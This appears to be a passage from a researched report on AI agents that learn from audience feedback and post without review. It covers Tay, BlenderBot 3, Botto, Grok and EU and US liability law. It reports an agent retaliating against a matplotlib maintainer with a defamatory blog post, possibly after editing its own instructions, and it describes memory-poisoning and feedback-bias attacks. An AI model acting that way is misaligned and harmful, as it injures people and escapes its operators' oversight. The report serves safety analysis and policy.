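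Biased user feedback may affect whether an agent becomes less safe with experience. In *MemEvoBench*, average failure rates showed no clear trend over three rounds without biased feedback (75.9%, 75.2% and 80.1%). With biased feedback, they rose from 71.6% to 84.9% and then 87.8%. An agent that learns from likes is more exposed to biased feedback than one that learns only from finished tasks.

Counting incidents over time isn't enough to tell whether accumulated experience is making an agent less safe in real use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email assistant through 1,867 real messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, dating from before the energy company's collapse. The assistant's violations accumulated faster over the months, but so did those of a copy with no memory, because the emails had become more numerous and more sensitive. A baking agent might likewise make more allergy mistakes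 in December because people bake more then.

### A long-run test of safety

Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoid this problem by putting a fixed set of requests to saved copies of the agent, much as in the comparison of four identical copies described earlier. Researchers could do the same with real accounts every week for at least six months, but count unsafe responses instead of measuring how far the answers have moved. If $U_t$ is the share of unsafe responses from the copy saved in week $t$, and $U_0$ is the share from the version released, the effect of learning is

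$$E_t = U_t - U_0$$

The tests would need to include openly harmful requests, ordinary requests, and requests that look ordinary but have a hidden reason to stop, since agents can do well on one kind and badly on another. They should also count the harmless requests an agent refuses, or an agent could score well by refusing everything. Some agents should update their weights, because the existing evidence on retraining comes mostly from small models and short runs.

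One agent would not be enough, however long it ran. If 1% of agents pick up a seriously bad lesson in any given month, a researcher who follows a single agent for six months has about a 6% chance of seeing it happen. Following 300 agents for one month gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

When an agent went wrong, the researchers would remove the bad lesson, let the agent resume learning, and keep testing it. This would provide evidence on whether repairs last, which Chen and colleagues found lacking.

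If $E_t$ stayed close to zero for nearly all agents and the repairs held, owners could reasonably treat harmless experience as safe for that model and that kind of memory. If $E_t$ rose slowly in most agents, regular testing and an occasional reset would probably be enough. Sudden jumps in a few agents would be the hardest to manage, because a monthly check could miss a bad lesson for weeks while the agent kept posting.

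## What has happened when agents learned or posted in public without review

A person who reads each post before it goes out can stop a bad one, whatever the agent has learned. Companies and hobbyists have run agents without this review since at least 2016. Several of these agents posted abuse or personal attacks, but the causes differed, and it isn't clear that the best-known failures involved any learning.

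### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Microsoft promised on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours the account was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets.

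The evidence that users taught Tay to be racist is thin, although that is the story usually told. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reports that some of the tweets came from users who asked Tay to repeat what they had written, which a program can do without learning anything. Other offensive tweets were not repetitions. When somebody asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up". That answer might have come from a lasting change caused by users' messages, from the text Microsoft used to build Tay, or from something earlier in the same conversation.

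Microsoft disclosed too little to settle whether Tay's rants came from learning or repetition. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability, but the company didn't describe the vulnerability. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quotes a spokesperson as saying that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which fits repetition at least as well as learning.

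Microsoft deleted tweets by its chatbot Tay and switched off the account, but reviewing every tweet before it was posted would have been impractical. Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute, so if each review took ten seconds, 17 people would have had to read without a break.

A week later, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing. The account got stuck in a loop and posted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers. This failure happened without any hostile users, and a limit on posts per minute would have prevented most of it.

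### Learning from public chats in batches

In August 2022, Meta released the chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, partly to find out whether a model could learn from the public without learning bad behavior from some of them. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu et al., 2022) describes an agent that "continually learns", but specifies in a footnote that training happens in large batches and that "the model is not updated online". A hostile user could provoke a bad reply but couldn't change the model's weights that day. A safety filter also replaced any reply it flagged as unsafe with a stock one, and Meta had months to study the conversations before training on them.

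Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks. They classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety filter flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter met that test. In those conversations, paid raters judged 23.0% of the users' messages inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of the bot's. When the researchers trained a smaller version of the bot on everything users had written, the share of its replies that an automatic judge rated as good fell from 83.3% to 79.0%.

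Users' ratings were more useful than their messages, but noisy. The paid raters approved of 89.7% of the replies users had liked and 82.5% of those users hadn't rated, so a like added little information. They also approved of 45.8% of the replies users had marked as inappropriate.

Xu and colleagues dealt with the noise by training a separate model to predict whether a reply was good. It matched paid raters 80.7% of the time when trained on 94,428 user ratings, and 88.8% when trained on only 22,928 careful ratings from the paid raters. Adding a filtered set of user ratings to the paid ones raised this to 89.2%.

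The researchers used this model to label the bot's past replies as good or bad, and trained the bot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. They then labelled the new version's replies and trained it again. After three rounds, raters judged 94.4% of the bot's replies good, up from 85.3%. Members of the public liked 3.47% of the new version's replies and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for the old version.

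The improvement to 94.4% comes from conversations that were safe up to the point of the reply, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles hostile users. The tests on the smaller version are more relevant to them. After learning from the predicted ratings, that version was better at chatting but no safer in the most hostile conversations, where it gave a safe reply 59.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% before.

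The chatbot needed separate safety training. The researchers first taught it one stock sentence for changing the subject, but it began using the sentence in harmless conversations too, and the share of good replies fell to 39.7%. They then varied the sentence and penalised its use in harmless conversations. This version replied safely 99.6% of the time in the most hostile conversations and was as good at ordinary chat as before the safety training. The safety figure is probably somewhat too high, because the same filter that scored the replies had also selected the training examples.

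### Telling helpers from trolls

When Xu and colleagues trained the full-sized bot, they also threw out replies labelled as good if they came from conversations with users who had written unsafe messages. The idea came from *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which tested ways of ignoring trolls. Ju and colleagues trained a small model to recognise unsafe messages from 200 labelled examples, about ten from each simulated user. Half the users were honest, and the rest misbehaved in one particular way.

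The filters work by prediction. The system trains a model on part of the data, has it predict the labels in the rest, and treats a label that disagrees with the prediction as suspicious. A user with many suspicious labels is probably a troll, which casts doubt on that user's other labels as well. One of the filters gives each example $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g(x)$$

where $f(x)$ measures how well its label agrees with the prediction, and $g(x)$ is the average agreement for the same user's other examples. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a doubtful label scores 0.6 by itself. If the user's other labels average 0.9, the total is 0.75. If they average 0.2, it is 0.4, and the system might discard the example.

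The filter that did best overall removes the worst users completely, then removes suspicious examples from everyone else. The table shows the trained model's error rate, which was 4% when all users were honest.

| What the hostile half did | No filter | Best overall filter | All bad data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 12% | 8% |
| The same, with harder messages | 29% | 11% | 5% |
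| Marked everything safe | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Marked everything unsafe | 22% | 10% | 5% |
| Often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Sent only subtle unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 28% | 5% |

In the last row, the filter did harm. Ju and colleagues suspect this was partly because nobody had supplied correctly labelled examples of the same kind to contradict the trolls. A public agent could face the same problem with any subject that only hostile users bring up. The filter also needs several messages from each user, so it can't assess a troll who opens a new account for every message.

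### Botto and its voters

In Botto, an art project that the artist Mario Klingemann designed, the audience has a formal role in deciding what the system publishes. Botto's documentation calls it "a fully autonomous artist". Its normal week goes as follows:

1. A program combines random words and phrases into prompts, and image models turn them into as many as 70,000 pictures.
2. A "taste model", which tries to predict how people will vote, picks 350 of them.
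3. These join 700 pictures left over from earlier rounds, and people vote on all 1,050.
4. The project records the winner on a blockchain as that week's work and puts it up for auction. The 349 pictures with the fewest voting points leave the pool.
5. The votes train the program that writes the prompts and the taste model.

Votes change Botto's prompts and which results people see, but the image models get no further training. When the system trains on votes, 500 votes from 500 people count for more than 2,000 from one person, so that no single voter dominates. The system also includes some unfamiliar pictures to avoid settling into one style too quickly.

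In an ordinary week, people compare a picture with about a thousand alternatives before it becomes an official Botto work. That is more review than most automated accounts get, and the one-week cycle leaves time to notice a problem. But *Who Chooses the Artwork?* (Yu and Wohl, 2026) argues that voters have less control than it seems, because they see only what the taste model has already selected. Klingemann and Hudson (2022) described a system that made 4,000 pictures a week and showed voters 350, or nearly 9%. If it made 70,000, those 350 would be 0.5%.

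Yu and Wohl also point out that outsiders can't inspect the weekly votes, and that recent seasons have had no vote in the thirteenth and final week, when the taste model chooses the work. The vote is a weak safeguard because one picture wins every week, and the normal cycle gives voters no way to decide that none should go out. Some voters have money in the project, and Klingemann told Fortune (2025) that voters may be torn between their own taste and what they think will sell. Voting on either basis doesn't involve judging whether a picture could hurt anyone.

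Botto has a rule against human interference but makes an exception for text. Members choose each work's description from five to ten drafts by language models, because the models' language "can be quite foul at times". Most creators' agents publish text, so they need this kind of human check more than they need a rule against interference.

### Grok's 16 hours

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people who mention it on X. In July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Nobody read its replies before they were posted.

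xAI explained the cause publicly within days. An update on the night of 7 July had added outdated instructions to Grok's input. They told it not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. After experimenting with the wording, xAI concluded that these lines had led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, when it should have refused. The company said that the fault was independent of the underlying model.

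The instructions and the thread were both part of the input $x$, while the weights $\Theta$ stayed the same, so Grok was copying its audience without learning from it. Engagement came in as an instruction rather than as a reward in training. xAI could therefore stop the behaviour without retraining, by switching off the replies and removing the instructions. Stopping it still took about 16 hours, as long as Tay had been online. If Grok had saved the extremist posts as lessons, removing the instructions might not have been enough.

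Testing the new instructions on a few dozen hostile threads before the update went live would have taken little effort and would probably have exposed the fault. Reading every reply before publication would have been impractical because the account was so busy.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The clearest case of an agent harming a particular person began in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular free library for drawing charts. The agent was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", and Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, closed the submission (Willison, 2026).

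In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer, Shambaugh, explains that he rejected the agent's contribution because the project required a human to be involved in new contributions and he had set the task aside for beginners. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name. It linked to the post in the discussion and commented, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted by Willison). It later posted an apology but left the attack online.

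The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. According to Shambaugh, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and claimed not to have ordered the attack or read it before it appeared. The operator had supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent reported that people were angry, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the attack. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

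The agent may have changed itself beforehand. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, and the standard version includes an invitation for the agent to update it "as you learn who you are". MJ Rathbun's copy described the agent as a "scientific programming God", included the instruction "Don't stand down", and allowed everything except being an "asshole" and leaking private information. The operator doesn't know when that instruction and a line about championing free speech were added or changed.

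If the agent wrote those lines, drift in its own instructions probably contributed to the attack. If the operator wrote them, the agent was following bad instructions and may have learned nothing. A dated history of the file would show who wrote them, but none has come to light. The file included an instruction to inform the user of any changes, but an operator who rarely read more than a summary could easily have missed such a message, and the change would have taken effect anyway.

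Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He bases this partly on a log of the agent's public activity, in which it worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but the operator could have sent it a single message during that time, and nobody outside can check the operator's account. Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator directed the attack, since an agent that attacks people when told to is also dangerous.

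Shambaugh could only close the submission and publish his own account. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair that attributed to him quotations an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article and apologised.

### How a false lesson can last

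Tay and Grok posted their worst messages in public, where staff could see them. If an agent keeps notes, a hostile user can do damage that is harder to notice and lasts longer by getting a false statement into its memory.

BlenderBot 3 checks each message for anything worth keeping and, if it finds something, saves a short summary in its memory. In an example from Shuster and colleagues, "Yes, it's all true, my cat is black!" might become "I have a black cat."

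A note about a cat does no harm if it is used for only one user, but a hostile user can do harm by getting the false claim that almond flour contains no nuts into a memory that a baking agent uses for all its followers. If the note doesn't record who made the claim or whether anyone disagreed, it looks just like a lesson from the owner. The agent can then repeat the claim whenever another follower asks for a nut-free cake, even if the hostile user never comes back. If the agent also posts a recipe based on the note and later reads that recipe, the claim will seem to have a second source.

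If the note came up in 1% of 2,000 daily conversations, 20 people a day would get the dangerous advice. Those conversations wouldn't look hostile, so filtering users' messages for abuse wouldn't help. Most people reviewing the replies could catch this error because they know that almonds are nuts, but many false claims are about things the reviewer doesn't know.

The owner therefore has to check what goes into memory as well as what comes out. In the experiments described earlier, it helped to require several independent sources for a shared lesson, and it also helped to label each note with its source. The owner could also forbid the agent to learn from the audience about a few subjects, such as allergies.

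### The argument over unreviewed posting

People who let agents post without review can point out that most of the messages are fine. In BlenderBot 3's ordinary conversations, raters judged only 0.59% of the bot's messages inappropriate. An influencer with a million followers can't approve thousands of replies a day, and a fan may not care about a reply that arrives a day late. Most mistakes are also trivial, such as an unfunny joke, and the owner can delete them.

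This is a reasonable case for thanking fans or telling them when the next video is due, but it weakens as the number of messages grows. Across all of BlenderBot 3's conversations, 1.1% of messages were inappropriate. That comes to about 30,000 of 2.76 million messages in 15 weeks, all of which had passed the safety filter.

It is also hard to know in advance whether the stakes are low. MJ Rathbun's job was to fix small bugs, and few people would have thought it needed close supervision. The danger was that it could also publish something completely different. An owner can limit this risk by letting the agent publish only certain kinds of post without approval. The baking agent, for example, could answer questions about oven temperatures by itself but need approval for anything about a named person, an illness or money.

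Deleting a bad post works only if someone is watching and acts quickly. Microsoft and xAI had staff who could do this, and their bots still ran for about 16 hours. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the attack and let the agent carry on. Deletion also comes too late for people who have already read the post, and it doesn't remove the content from articles that have repeated it.

### Review before posting, sampling and filters

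An owner who wants some review has three main options. To compare their drawbacks, suppose an account sends 1,000 posts and replies a day, ten of them harmful, and a person needs 30 seconds to read each post or reply.

Reading everything before it goes out takes more than eight hours a day. It is the only method that could stop all ten harmful posts, but the reviewer has to recognise them. The disagreement between BlenderBot 3's users and its paid raters suggests that people often differ about what is acceptable, so the reviewer needs written rules.

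Reading a random 5% after publication takes 25 minutes. The chance that the sample includes at least one of $n$ harmful posts is

$$1 - 0.95^{n}$$

which is 5% for a single post, 40% for ten and 90% for 45. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover a fault that keeps recurring, such as Grok's, as long as somebody reads the sample throughout the day. It would almost certainly miss a single post like the attack on Shambaugh, and by the time anyone read that post it would already be public.

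An automatic filter can check every post before it is published. If it catches 90% of the harmful posts and wrongly stops 5% of the others, it will hold back nine harmful posts and about 50 harmless ones, and let one harmful post through. A person can read the held posts in half an hour. This looks like the best of the three options, but only if the filter works as well with real followers as it did in tests.

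BlenderBot 3's filter scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four standard collections of messages but 51 on messages from the public, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The comparison is a little unfair, because the filter had already blocked the unsafe replies it could recognise, leaving those it couldn't. After Xu and colleagues retrained it on conversations that people had labelled, it scored 98. People therefore need to keep reading a sample of what a filter lets through, so that they can correct it when users find new ways around it.

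It makes sense for a busy account to use a filter to hold back risky posts, have a person read those and a small sample of the rest, and limit posting speed to stop the agent if it gets stuck. A creator who publishes ten posts a day doesn't need any of this, because reading them all before publishing takes five minutes.

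## Who is legally responsible when an agent changes after release

Suppose the baking agent learns that its followers like posts about health. It first posts that cinnamon may help with blood sugar, and each stronger version of the claim gets more likes. Eight months later, it tells a follower with diabetes that two cinnamon buns a day can replace her tablets. She stops taking them and ends up in hospital.

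Three parties contributed to this. A vendor supplied the language model, a builder turned it into an agent with a memory and sold it, and an operator, the baker, ran it for an audience. None of them wrote the claim or tested the version of the agent that made it. The European Union has detailed rules relevant to such a case, but they are spread over several laws with different tests for who is responsible. Some of the rules won't apply until 2027 or 2028.

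### When a changed agent counts as a new product

The EU's AI Act deals with changes after release through the idea of a "substantial modification", which Schnurr (2026) explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (roughly, whoever develops it and offers it under their own name) must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets requirements for things such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

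A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. The changed system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change becomes the provider of the new system and takes on a provider's duties.

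Applied strictly, this could require a system that learns every day to be assessed every day. Article 43(4) therefore makes an exception for high-risk systems that keep learning. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change isn't a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered the change, so it isn't enough for a provider to announce that the system will learn. Schnurr notes that the learning must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

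Providers can choose how broadly to describe the planned changes. A broad description means more work at the start and fewer assessments later.

It isn't always clear which changes fall outside the plan. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. If the retailer feeds it staff performance reviews, adds video analysis and starts using it to decide promotions, that is probably a substantial modification. If the retailer only retrains the system each year on the latest applications, it is less clear whether that counts, even though the retraining might change how the system treats different groups of applicants. It is also unclear whether a vendor makes a substantial modification by replacing the underlying model.

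A planned change to one system can also disrupt another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates the scores under a plan declared in advance, which is probably allowed. But the alarm system may then work less well, even though nobody has changed it. An agent that combines one company's model with another's memory tool could have the same problem.

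Article 15(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, also requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that is biased against one group, so fewer people from that group get jobs. If the system retrains on those hiring results, it becomes more biased. An agent that posts sensational claims because earlier ones got more reactions is in a similar feedback loop.

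The other rule, Article 72, requires providers to monitor a high-risk system throughout its life after release, by collecting and analysing data on its performance and checking that it still complies. This would suit a learning agent, since it can pass one test and fail the next.

Most content agents are not high-risk, so these rules don't apply to them. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component or product that needs outside assessment under certain EU safety laws, or if its purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Writing recipes and answering fans are not on the list, so the baker's agent needs no assessment, either before release or when it rewrites its memory each night.

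The requirements don't apply yet, even to high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas. For systems covered by product safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

In general, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply with the regulation only if its design changes significantly after that date. The regulation does not define how much learning counts as a design change, so some providers may argue that even years of learning do not.

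### Whether an agent can drift into a high-risk use

An agent can become high-risk if someone changes its intended purpose. If the baker advertised the agent as a diabetes coach, it might well count as a medical device, and the high-risk rules could then apply. The baker would become the provider of the new system and need to have it assessed.

In the cinnamon case, though, nobody changed the agent's purpose. The intended purpose depends on what the provider designed and advertised the agent to do, and officially this one still gives baking advice. Schnurr sees the same difficulty with general-purpose agents that can plan and use tools, because they may start doing work in a high-risk area without anyone having deployed them for it. Schnurr considers the present rule poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour.

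The Commission has begun to address this in its draft guidelines on high-risk systems. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines cover agents that coordinate linked actions if those actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help with an agent that screens job applicants in several small steps, but it is less clear whether the guidelines would cover a baking agent that has learned to give medical advice.

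Retraining the model on audience comments is unlikely to bring a creator under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models either, because it would use far too little computing power. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on those models suggest treating someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

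### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the idea of planned changes further than the EU has. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed it to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI software include three parts:

- a description of each planned modification, specific enough for somebody to test it, including whether the update will be automatic and whether it will be the same on every device;
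- a protocol for carrying it out, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how users will receive the update and learn about it;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each modification, alone and in combination with the others.

If $P$ is the set of modifications in the plan, $A$ the current device and $\delta$ a proposed update, the maker can release the update without going back to the FDA only if

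$$\delta \in P \quad\text{and}\quad Q_j(A+\delta) \ge q_j \ \text{ for every test } j$$

where $Q_j$ is the updated device's score on test $j$ and $q_j$ is the pass mark in the protocol. An update that is in the plan but fails a test must not go out. An update outside the plan falls under the ordinary rule, so the maker needs a new authorisation first if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

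A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of intensive care software that raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker has planned to retrain it to give fewer false alarms, and is allowed to release that improvement if tests confirm it. During the retraining, the maker discovers that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. This ability may be more valuable, but it wasn't in the plan, so the maker has to go back to the FDA before offering it.

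These plans amount to an update gate backed by law. They don't apply to a baking agent. Because the maker has to name the changes in advance, a plan would also be hard to write for an agent that could learn anything from any comment. But a builder could voluntarily write a narrower plan that ruled out lessons about illnesses. The cinnamon claim would then have been outside the plan, however many people liked it.

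### Who pays for harm from learned behaviour

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

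Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to Recital 32, people can legitimately expect manufacturers to design software so that it doesn't develop dangerous behaviour, so a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The builder of an agent therefore can't escape liability simply by showing that the agent developed the harmful behaviour on its own.

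The manufacturer's control over the product after release matters as much as the product's ability to learn. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on the market. That would usually be true of learned behaviour, so the defence would defeat most claims. The new directive removes the defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can still supply updates, either itself or through somebody else. A builder that hosts the baking agent and updates it every month plainly has control.

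The manufacturer can still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it had control, unless the member state has excluded that defence. Given the experiments of the past two years, the manufacturer would find it hard to argue that nobody could have known agents may learn bad behaviour from approval.

If the baker substantially modifies the agent without the builder's involvement, for example by replacing its safety instructions, the baker becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Continual learning can also count as a substantial modification under the directive, and the product is then treated as newly marketed from the time of the change. An agent sold in November 2026 might therefore come under the new rules if its learning in 2027 substantially modified it. Free open-source software developed and supplied outside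 commercial activity is exempt.

The directive has two limits that matter for content agents. The first is that it compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It covers the kind of harm suffered by the follower in hospital, but not money lost on the agent's investment tips or attacks on a person's reputation, such as MJ Rathbun's on Scott Shambaugh.

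The other limit is that the new directive covers software but not information, such as the content of e-books and media files. This keeps a distinction the EU's Court of Justice drew in 2021, when it considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. The author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court decided that the inaccurate health advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

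The builder would argue that the cinnamon claim was information, and the follower would argue that it was the output of defective software. The follower has the better argument if the agent composed a reply for her alone, drawing on its memory and on what she had told it about her illness. If she read the claim in a public post, the claim looks much more like the newspaper column. The directive is too new for a court to have settled the point.

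Proving the defect could also be difficult, since the agent's memory may have changed by the time she sues. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules help the follower most if someone has logged what the agent learned.

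Operators mostly face negligence claims under national law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. A small tribunal's decision doesn't bind European courts, but another court seems unlikely to accept the same argument from a small business such as a bakery.

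The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. It withdrew it in 2025, so the outcome of these claims depends on each country's law.

### Whether unreviewed posts need a label

Article 50 of the AI Act covers content agents, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

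Providers must design any AI system that talks to people so that they know they are dealing with an AI. This includes bots on social networks and AI companions. An agent should also disclose whom it is acting for. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator avoided this disclosure for days. A clear notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but periodic reminders are probably needed if the agent gives health advice or followers may become attached to it. The disclosure duties for the baking agent could therefore grow without its builder knowing, as the agent learned to talk about diabetes.

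A creator can also count as a provider. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the provider's duties apply both to the company that made the model and to organisations that put their own brand on a chatbot. Providers of systems that generate content must also mark that content in a form that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

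The deployer, the person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority, must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Such matters include public health and consumer safety, and one of the Commission's examples is a lifestyle website's article on how diets affect a particular disease. A private message isn't "published", so the cinnamon claim would need this disclosure in a public post but not in a one-to-one chat, where the general notice applies instead.

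People who use AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label anything. The baker isn't exempt, because anyone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional. Living outside the EU doesn't necessarily exempt someone either, since the duty also covers deployers who foresee that people in the EU will see the text.

No label is necessary if a human has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission interprets this exception strictly:

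- The reviewer must examine the substance and have relevant knowledge of the subject, and the review must include fact-checking.
- A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't count.
- If an AI system makes a substantive change after a person has signed the text off, the exception no longer applies.
- The name or role of whoever is responsible, with contact details, should be easy for the public to find.

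A baker who reads every post before it goes out may therefore still have to label the ones about diabetes. The baker can probably check an oven temperature, but would need reliable sources or somebody who knows the subject to check a claim about blood sugar. Reviewing the agent's updates wouldn't be enough, because the exception applies to each text individually. A filter that holds back only risky posts wouldn't be enough either, because posts on matters of public interest that pass it automatically would still need a label.

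The labelling rule covers only text that no human has reviewed or edited, so it applies to agents that publish without supervision, at least when they write about public affairs or health. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most* suggests that this limit may leave the rule with little practical effect, which may be right for newspapers, since they have editors anyway.

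A more serious weakness is that the operator can comply with Article 50 by labelling every post without reviewing any of them, so a labelled post can still be false. Followers can see from the label that an AI wrote the cinnamon claim, but not that the AI learned it from likes.

The penalties are also small for small operators. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, and for small and medium-sized companies the lower of the two applies. If the baking business takes in €80,000 a year, the maximum is

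$$0.03 \times 80{,}000 = 2{,}400$$

euros. That is proportionate to the baker's income, but hiring somebody to check every health post would probably cost more.

### Whether an audience's words may train an agent

A follower's comment is usually personal data if it can be linked to them, even if the comment is public. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whoever decides to train an agent on such comments needs a legal basis, most likely consent or "legitimate interests".

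Consent must be informed, specific and freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. An operator relying on legitimate interests doesn't have to ask first. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, accepted that this basis can cover the training of AI models. The operator must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the interests and reasonable expectations of the people concerned. Those people have a right to object, which in practice means an opt-out.

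In May 2025, the higher regional court in Cologne, Germany, allowed training on this basis. It refused to stop Meta from training its AI on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram, partly because users could opt out. The ruling was preliminary and concerned a very large company's use of public data, so it doesn't settle whether a creator may train on private messages.

Health information has stronger protection. The follower mentioned her diabetes to get an answer, and the baker would normally need the follower's explicit consent to save that detail as a lesson or train on it. An agent that learns from everything it reads will collect such details even if nobody decided that it should, so filtering what enters its memory is a legal precaution as well as a safety one.

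These rules may change. The Digital Omnibus on AI left the GDPR largely unchanged, but a separate proposal would amend it. As of July, that proposal still had to go through the legislative process (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

The best-known ruling on training a chatbot on people's conversations comes from South Korea. In December 2020 the company Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the personality of a 20-year-old student. It attracted about 750,000 users in three weeks. The company then withdrew it because it had made hostile remarks about minorities and users complained that it was revealing personal details. Scatter Lab had trained it on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people, who had uploaded their KakaoTalk chats to the company's other apps, including one that analysed couples' messages and gave relationship advice.

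In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The company argued that users had agreed to a privacy policy that mentioned the development of new services. The commission found that this wasn't enough, because people seeking relationship advice can't be expected to foresee that their messages will be used to develop a chatbot. Scatter Lab had also failed to remove names, phone numbers and addresses from the messages before using them for training.

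The ruling also covered the use of the messages as replies. Lee Luda chose its replies to users from about 100 million sentences that real people had written. A modern agent does something similar when it saves a fan's words as a note and retrieves them for somebody else, so an operator can't avoid the problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged. The commission didn't forbid training on conversations, but it required the company to tell people clearly what it would do and get their consent.

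If a follower asks the baker to delete a comment, the baker can remove it from a memory file, but removing its influence from retrained weights may mean training again from an earlier checkpoint.

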